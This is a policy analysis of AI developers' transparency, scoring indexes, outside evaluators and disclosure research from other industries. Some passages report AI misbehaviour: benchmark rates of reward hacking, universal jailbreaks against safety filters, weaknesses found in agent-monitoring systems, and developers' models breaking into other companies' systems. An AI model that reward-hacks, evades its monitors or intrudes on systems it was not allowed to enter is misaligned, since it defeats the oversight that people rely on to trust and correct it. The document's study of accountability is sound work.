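Much of what AI developers publish is hard to check, and some publish very little. Researchers have scored companies against fixed lists of questions to measure how much they disclose. Outside evaluators have gained more access to developers' models, documents and staff, but the terms vary a lot between companies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

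Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published an index that scores how open developers are about their foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after its release. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it has published enough detail.

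The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025 (the researchers' own summary gives 40), close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any year of the index, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do.

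The fall of 17 points overstates how much more secretive developers became. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators for the first time, adding new topics and setting stricter criteria for several old ones. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points. The index also added DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so adding these four lowered the average by about 8 points, roughly half of the fall.

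Companies also cooperated less. In 2024 every scored company wrote a report for the researchers, and the reports included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write one, down from 74%. The researchers had to compile the information on six companies themselves, including Anthropic, whose score fell by 5 points. Companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher, so some of the fall in scores reflects unwillingness to take part in the index rather than a change in what companies tell the public.

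Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Harder questions can't easily explain drops that large, since Writer and IBM improved on the same questions.

The 2025 index was still the latest edition in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), but it is out of date as a guide to current products. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists models including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, all of which have newer successors.

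### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares what companies publish with what they promised. The researchers scored the 16 companies that signed the White House pledges between July 2023 and July 2024. They divided the eight pledges into 30 indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety tests, and gave one point for each indicator on which they found enough evidence. They counted only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

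The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. They averaged 17% on this promise, and 11 scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. The study is therefore better evidence about the pledges than about the companies. The White House didn't ask companies to prove that they had kept their promises, so outsiders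 couldn't tell which ones had. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require each company to publish a report on what it did, for example six months after signing.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, mixes disclosure with judgments about safety itself. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit.

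| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | F |

Anthropic received the highest overall grade of the nine developers, but it was only a C+. The experts criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger limits. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to break down before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

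The information-sharing grade is an imperfect measure of openness. It covers whether a company publishes technical details and incident reports, but also whether it answered the institute's survey and endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that was fully open could therefore still lose credit for not endorsing the call.

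The three scoring projects also rank the same companies differently. OpenAI came first on the White House pledges and second on the AI Safety Index, but second to last on the 2025 transparency index among the six companies scored in all three editions. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index but zero on the pledge to protect model weights. An investor using one of these rankings would first need to know what it measures.

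### What large companies say about AI risk

Most companies exposed to AI risk don't develop frontier models. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research group MIT FutureTech, examined the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. A language model classified the relevant passages, and human reviewers checked the result for each company and risk.

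Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%), which works out to about 65% of companies outside the top 100. Five risks, including discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, made up more than half of all acknowledgements.

Of the sampled companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Saeri and colleagues also compared the documents with the opinions of 272 experts. Companies were more likely to mention a risk if the experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it, but not if the experts held them most responsible for dealing with it.

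The study excludes Anthropic and OpenAI because their shares don't trade publicly. Both have published far more about misalignment than the 15% figure would suggest, so that figure is a poor guide to disclosure by the frontier developers with the longest risk reports. The study's standard is also low, since a company could meet it with one sentence about a risk and no plan to reduce it.

### Whether required filings are more informative

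In 2025 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies were disclosing AI risks more often in their 10-K filings but were writing mainly about legal and competitive concerns, according to Saeri and colleagues. We would expect this, given the legal test of materiality. An advisory committee to the SEC has called US companies' AI disclosures "uneven and inconsistent".

Investors don't necessarily learn more when more companies mention AI risk. Investors can sue over misleading filings, so companies have a reason to list every danger they can think of, but less reason to say which ones are serious. A warning that AI "may expose us to litigation" could appear in almost any company's filing, so investors can't use it to see how one company differs from its rivals.

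Required disclosures can still be more informative than voluntary ones. Anthropic's S-1 included a statement about its automated-research threshold that its system card did not, and the statement was too specific to Anthropic for any other developer to copy into its own filing. This suggests that legal liability can lead a company to disclose specific facts when it has something important to report. But this is only one case, and the 10-K findings suggest that many filings are closer to general warnings.

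Dunstan Allison-Hope, a consultant, and Sam Wallace of the nonprofit Partnership on AI argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that investors need a different kind of document from the ones developers now write. They write that benchmark results may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors. Investors would learn more from an account of what a company's main risks are and which executive or director is responsible for them. They would also need this account in the same format every year and from every company, which neither system cards nor risk factors currently provide.

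### Do more open companies have better safety records?

All these studies measure what companies publish, which can differ widely from what they do. A company earns a point on the transparency index for disclosing its risk thresholds, whether or not the thresholds are sensible. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

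The institute finished collecting evidence in June, before Anthropic disclosed its eleven-month filter failure in August. The experts therefore gave Anthropic the best grades in the industry without knowing about one of its most serious lapses.

The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison of whether companies that disclose more are also safer, though none of the scoring studies was designed to test this. Its grades for current harms depend partly on how models perform on safety benchmarks run by outside groups, and partly on matters such as privacy, incidents and military use. If the letter grades are converted into points, the grades for information sharing and current harms have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.

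That is weak evidence that more open companies are safer. There are only nine companies, and the experts knew which company they were grading, so a good impression in one area could have influenced their grades in another. The richest developers can also afford both longer reports and better safeguards. And Z.ai disclosed less than Meta but got a better grade for current harms.

Independent tests give more mixed results. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, as iAfrica reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing its task properly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. These rates match the companies' order on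 the AI Safety Index fairly well, but Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%, higher than Grok 4.7's, although Google DeepMind ranks third on the index and xAI seventh.

Google did much better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, the best result in the test. A company's safety record therefore depends on the model and the danger being examined, so a single disclosure score can't predict all of these results.

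Counting publicly known accidents would be even less reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the AI Safety Index, and both reported in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Developers that look for such incidents and publish them will seem to have more than developers that do neither. A fairer study would check whether one year's disclosure scores predict how well each company's models do in the next year's independent tests.

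### Models that developers use internally

Public documents mostly cover the models that companies sell, but developers also use powerful models to write their own code, run experiments and train other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report four kinds of facts about these uses: what the models can do, what staff use them for, what safeguards apply, and who may use them and under what rules.

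Some of the items would be quite revealing, such as how long a developer's models usually work without human guidance (from seconds to days), what share of the changes to its training system a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to fool its own monitoring systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test results after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

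These facts would help outsiders judge how fast a developer is automating its research and how much damage a faulty model could do. Competitors could also use them to learn how the developer works, and might move much of their own computing power to internal research if they learned that the developer had done so. Charnock and colleagues think developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside groups, but they accept that summaries can't remove the risk of embarrassment. A developer therefore has the strongest reason to keep quiet about the practices that outsiders would find most worrying, such as letting models change training code without human review.

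Sharing details privately also has a drawback, because investors may never see them. Partnership on AI studied how 13 providers document the effects of their models after release. Its researchers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Their *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* describes uneven progress and warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead developers to share information privately. A confidential report may give a regulator good reason to trust a developer, but investors without access to it can rely only on the regulator's reaction.

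### Tests that outsiders can repeat, and early access

The simplest way for a developer to make a claim checkable is to publish the questions, prompts and computer code behind the test, so that anyone with access to the model can run it again. Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish too little detail for this, and that no company adequately disclosed how much of its training data overlapped with its tests. If a model has already seen the answers in training, repeating the test would give the same misleadingly good result.

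Repeatable methods are less useful for testing the most dangerous abilities, since publishing detailed questions about biological weapons might help someone build one. Outsiders also can't repeat a test on a model the company hasn't released. For these reasons, some developers let selected groups test models before release. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things.

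Early testers have found faults that developers missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK and US government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen their filters.

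Such tests show more about a model than about the company that built it. A tester might find that a filter works well without learning that the company had switched it off for some users. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes, usually through unpublished contracts.

### Reviews of risk reports

Reviewers of a risk report can see more than the published text. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, the company gave METR existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk, but it evaluated Anthropic's argument rather than building its own from scratch.

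METR has also checked what Anthropic removed from its reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged, among other things, how much Anthropic had cut from the public version and whether its reasons were good. METR saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February risk report, along with a draft of an internal review, when it reviewed the section on automated research. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

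In another exercise, several developers let METR examine their most capable internal models and the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies decided which confidential facts could be made public. They could therefore have kept an embarrassing fact out of the public report even if METR considered it important.

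Outsiders with deeper access have reported findings less favorable to developers. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration of the company's research. Separately, Charnock and colleagues note that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Reading Anthropic's documents alone would not have revealed them.

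Limited time also restricts what reviewers can check. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of the reviewers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The public learned more from their investigation than it could have from OpenAI's account alone, but such a short visit can't establish that nothing else went wrong.

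### Levels of assurance

The word "independent" can describe a two-day visit or months of work inside a company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor can offer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
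| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater confidence, with fewer facts taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help investors and regulators avoid reading too much into an audit. If a developer passes an AAL-1 audit, outsiders still have to trust much of the information it gave the auditor. Only AAL-4 would let them rule out serious deception, and Brundage and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. They call for research and trials to make the higher levels possible.

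They would have auditors examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would expire when those conditions changed. This matters for AI because a developer can alter a model or its safeguards within days of an audit. An annual review like the one Anthropic has promised could become misleading within a week of the reviewers signing it.

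Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain influence if governments or investors demanded more audits. That is a reason to look carefully at the paper's case for auditing. However, Brundage and colleagues also want a separate body to set standards for auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, much as a US oversight board supervises the auditors of company accounts.

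### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit such evaluators. They had also signed a White House accord on superintelligence that included a pledge to work with independent assessors, so their programs were legally voluntary but followed strong political pressure.

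Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six METR employees computers, office space and access to its internal systems. The employees can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this access as a way to be accountable for information that would be unsafe or commercially harmful to publish.

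METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic can require narrow cuts, and METR can object to them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they contain. The report also describes earlier talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

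OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train.

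| Evaluator | Subject of its work | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
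| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in one large training run, and later the monitoring system | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

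Apollo's publication terms show how much an outsider can verify at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its findings.

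Critics pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

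Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, argued that a company can't choose the staff and materials that assessors see and still call the result independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered the four assessors credible and was glad that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but he agreed that the program fell short of Altman's promise.

Judging by the published terms, both criticisms are fair. OpenAI's assessors can test specific claims in depth, which is far more than a reader of a system card can do. METR's access at Anthropic is better suited to finding problems nobody thought to ask about, because its staff can follow a lead from one internal system to another. By the levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 and OpenAI's narrower assessments look closer to AAL-1.

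A reliable finding requires more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money may hesitate to criticize it. METR, which doesn't charge for its evaluations, announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. That funding lets it turn down a developer that offers bad terms, although it still relies on developers for access.

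Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that cover conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues want to go further and find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

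OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz took the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives but thought its work for OpenAI looked a lot like contracting. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives investors and regulators less reason to trust OpenAI than a study meant mainly to inform the public would.

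### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

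The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

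Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorized them to share. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator. But whichever side is right, other employees may say less if they aren't sure which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the evaluator may never learn what it has missed.

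OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors, published five weeks later, make permission clearer by naming the employees who may speak freely with them. Under the same rules, the company learns when an assessor wants a substantive conversation with anyone else. An employee with bad news about OpenAI's safety work would have to decide whether to share it under those conditions.

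## Investors and disclosure in other industries

AI developers have published safety documents for only a few years, and for most of that time Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares whose price could show how investors reacted. In other industries, accounting researchers have measured since the 1990s how investors respond when companies publish more about their finances, pollution, computer security or accidents. Companies that disclose more tend to pay less for capital, but it is hard to tell whether disclosure is the reason. The strongest evidence comes from laws that forced companies to disclose, and it shows more clearly that workplaces became safer and emissions fell than that trust grew.

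### Voluntary disclosure and cheaper capital

The cost of equity is the yearly return that shareholders demand for holding a company's shares. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from share prices and forecasts. In *Disclosure Level and the Cost of Capital*, Botosan (1997) scored the voluntary information in the 1990 annual reports of 122 manufacturers. Botosan then compared the scores with each company's estimated cost of equity, allowing for company size and for how closely the shares followed the market.

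Botosan found that among companies that few analysts followed, those that disclosed more had a lower cost of equity. One extra point on the study's disclosure score was associated with a cost of equity about 0.28 percentage points lower, or $2.8 million a year on $1 billion of equity. The study found no such link among companies that many analysts followed, perhaps because analysts pass on information that annual reports leave out. It covers a single year and relies on a score that Botosan designed.

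Later results were more mixed. Botosan and Plumlee (2002), in *A re-examination of disclosure level and the expected cost of equity capital*, again found a lower cost of equity at companies with fuller annual reports, but a higher cost at companies that gave out more timely information during the year. The second finding contradicted the theory but matched what managers had said about such disclosures. Among the 95 listed companies in Austria, Germany, Sweden and Denmark covered by *The impact of voluntary disclosure on cost of equity capital estimates*, forward-looking information was associated with a lower cost of equity and historical information with a higher one. An AI developer therefore can't assume that every kind of disclosure will please investors. System cards, which come out with each new model, are more like timely disclosures than annual reports.

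Other researchers looked at trading costs. Dealers sell shares for slightly more than they pay for them, and the difference is called the bid-ask spread. They widen the spread when they fear trading with someone better informed, so a narrow spread suggests that investors feel less at a disadvantage. Leuz and Verrecchia (1999), in *The economic consequences of increased disclosure*, studied German companies that had switched from German accounting rules to international or American ones, which required much more disclosure. They chose Germany because American companies already disclosed so much that a little more might make no visible difference.

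Switching to international or American accounting rules cut spreads by an average of 35% and raised daily trading by 50%, according to Sackley's (2002) summary in *The Economic Consequences of Increased Disclosure*. Share prices were no steadier overall, and those of rarely traded companies became more volatile. The choice between the two sets of rules made no difference, which Leuz and Verrecchia took as strong evidence that the commitment to disclose mattered more than the particular standard. They did not measure the cost of capital, but expected it to fall as the shares became easier to trade.

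A company that adopts an outside accounting standard has to report bad years as well as good ones. AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The German results therefore probably overstate what a developer could gain by publishing a framework.

### Social responsibility and computer security

Social responsibility reports are closer to AI safety documents, because they cover a company's effects on other people. In *Voluntary Non-Financial Disclosure and the Cost of Equity Capital*, Dhaliwal, Li and colleagues (2010) followed companies that published such a report for the first time. The sample in the 2011 published version runs from 1993 to 2007.

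Companies with a better social record than others in their industry had a lower cost of equity after their first report. They also attracted more long-term institutional investors and more analysts, whose forecasts became more accurate and closer to one another. In the next two years, companies that had started reporting were more likely than others to sell new shares, and they raised more money when they did. In a follow-up, *Corporate social responsibility disclosure and the cost of equity capital*, the same researchers found that disclosure was associated with a lower cost of equity across 31 countries.

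The benefit went to companies with good records, so investors could apparently tell a good record from a well-written report. They may find this harder with AI developers, since outsiders know little about a developer's safety record beyond what the developer tells them.

Computer security is an even closer comparison, because a company that describes its weaknesses may alarm customers and help attackers. Gordon, Loeb and Sohail (2010), in *Market Value of Voluntary Disclosures*, searched American securities filings for voluntary statements about security. Of 20,907 cases, each covering one company in one year, only 1,641 (about 8%) included such a statement. The companies that made these statements had higher stock market values, after allowing for other influences.

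This measure of disclosure is crude. A company counted as disclosing its vulnerabilities if it discussed any at all, so one vague sentence scored the same as a detailed account. Disclosure also does not show that a company spends enough on security. In an article from the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), Gordon warned that company spending was not keeping up with the growing importance of the problem, even as disclosure increased.

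Hedge Fund Alpha's *SEC Cybersecurity Guidelines* describes research in which share prices generally fell when companies added new security warnings to their filings. Investors apparently read the warnings as a sign of danger rather than of attentive managers.

Both results could be true because Gordon and colleagues compared companies that disclosed with companies that did not, while the later research followed prices when a company disclosed something new. Suppose a careful company is worth $11 billion and a careless but otherwise identical one is worth $10 billion. If the careful company reveals a fault and its value falls by $200 million, it is still worth more than its rival. A drop in a developer's share price after a candid risk report would therefore not prove that investors had lost confidence in its managers.

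### Better companies may choose to disclose

All four groups of researchers faced the same difficulty, because companies decide for themselves whether to disclose. Imagine 100 well-run companies whose shareholders demand a return of 8%, and 100 badly run ones whose shareholders demand 10%. Disclosure has no effect on either figure, but 80 of the well-run companies disclose and only 20 of the badly run ones do. The average cost of equity, which is the return shareholders demand, will be 8.4% for the companies that disclose and 9.6% for the others. A researcher who couldn't see how well each company was run might conclude that disclosure lowers the cost of equity by 1.2 percentage points.

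In this example, disclosure is a useful sign of good management, since four out of five companies that disclose are well run. But a badly run company that started disclosing would save nothing, because its shareholders already know how it is run. Evidence that better companies disclose more can therefore support using disclosure to identify good companies, but it doesn't show that disclosure itself earns trust.

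Researchers try to solve the problem by comparing companies that are alike in other ways:

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers allowed for | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botosan | Higher and lower disclosure scores in one year | Size and market risk | Better managers may write fuller reports |
| Leuz and Verrecchia | German companies that switched accounting rules and those that did not | Performance, size and foreign listings | Companies that switched may have courted investors in other ways |
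| Dhaliwal and colleagues | Companies before and after a first social report | Social record compared with industry peers | Companies may start reporting when they expect to need money |
| Gordon and colleagues | Filings with and without statements on security | Other influences on market value | Companies that mention security may be better run in general |

Timing also complicates Dhaliwal and colleagues' results. Companies were more likely to start reporting after a year in which their cost of equity was high, and unusually high figures tend to fall on their own. That alone can't easily explain why the benefit went to companies with better social records, but a company preparing to sell shares might also be improving its accounts or strengthening its board, which could also lower that cost. Researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure, and the quality of management, which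 matters most here, is one of the hardest to measure.

### Do polluters disclose more or less?

Two theories make opposite predictions about whether companies that disclose more pollute less. Economists expect clean companies to disclose more, because they have good news that polluters can't match. Other scholars expect polluters to disclose more, because they need to defend their reputation.

Patten (2002) found that American companies with worse environmental performance disclosed more. In *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) studied 191 companies from the five most polluting industries in the US and found that cleaner companies disclosed more. They measured only voluntary disclosures, using a new index designed to capture a company's real commitment to the environment. The index emphasized facts that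 a polluter would find hard to imitate.

Clarkson and colleagues also found signs of reputation management that the economic theory couldn't explain. According to Sustainability Reports' *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most*, companies that disclosed after bad publicity tended to give "soft" information that is hard to verify, such as general statements about their approach to the environment. They did not necessarily pollute less afterwards.

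*Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?*, which pools earlier studies, finds no link on average between how much companies disclose and their environmental performance. Differences in what researchers count may explain part of this. Suppose a clean company publishes eight checkable facts and two vague promises, while a polluter publishes two facts and eight promises. The two would score the same on the amount disclosed, but the clean company would score higher if only checkable facts counted.

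A system card's length is therefore a poor guide to how well a developer manages risk. In Clarkson's terms, a result that outsiders can repeat is closer to a hard disclosure, while a statement that the company takes safety seriously is closer to a soft one. Anthropic's 0.01% figure for models working around safety checks falls between the two.

### Mine owners and their safety records

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The clause required any company that owned an American mine and filed reports with the SEC to include the mine's safety record in those reports.

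The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, had already been posting the records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and the records named individual mines, whose ultimate owners could be hard to trace. For example, PacifiCorp, a part-owner of the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming, belonged to Warren Buffett's conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway through an energy subsidiary.

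The new law made each company add up the serious violations, proposed fines and deaths at its mines and report them in its quarterly and annual filings. If an inspector found an imminent danger and ordered miners out of an area, the company also had to file an 8-K within four business days. Unlike most securities disclosure rules, the law had no materiality test, so companies had to report even violations too small to matter to investors.

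In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) used the law to test whether publishing the same facts in a more prominent place changes anything. They compared the mines of 151 companies that had to comply, which averaged 24 mines each, with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Their data ran from 2002 to 2013.

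Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at one group of mines with the change at the other. Suppose violations fell from 10 to 7 at the first group and from 10 to 8 at the second. Better equipment or stricter inspectors might explain a fall of 2 at both. The extra fall of 1 at the first group, or 10% of the starting level, is the estimated effect of the law. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the law, but they can start at different levels of safety.

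Relative to the other mines, those covered by the law had about 11% fewer violations per hour of inspection. Injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week, including fatal ones, fell by 13%. But coal miners at the affected companies also produced 7.1% less per hour. Christensen and colleagues estimated that labor costs equaled 12.5% of a coal mine's revenue, so the extra labor cost was about 0.9% of revenue. They published the study in 2017 as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, with the same main conclusions about violations, injuries and productivity.

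Minor violations, which companies did not have to report to investors, fell along with the serious ones that they now had to report. This suggests inspectors were not going easier on companies by relabeling serious violations as minor, since minor violations should then have risen. Inspectors could hardly have hidden serious injuries, either.

Public anger after the disaster is another possible explanation, since it might have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at 2006, when Congress tightened the rules for all mines after another fatal accident that drew similar press attention. The two groups of mines responded in the same way. They had also followed similar trends in the decade before the 2010 law, and matching mines by size and type barely changed the results. These checks make the study much stronger than any of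 the four on voluntary disclosure, although Christensen and colleagues couldn't entirely rule out some other change in 2010 that affected only listed companies.

### How shareholders responded to dangerous mines

Christensen and colleagues then examined share prices with an event study, which compares a company's actual return after some news with the return expected without it. The 8-K reports of imminent danger lowered the owner's share price by an average of 0.41% over two days. That would cost a company worth $10 billion about $41 million, a large sum given that MSHA's fines for all American mines in 2011 totaled about $152 million. The estimate is imprecise, though, and barely passes a lenient test of statistical significance.

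| News | Average change in share price |
|---|---|
| Any 8-K report of imminent danger | −0.41% |
| Report about a coal mine | −0.77% |
| Report about another kind of mine | −0.14% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| First report by a company that filed several | −2.02% |
| Its later reports | −0.55% |

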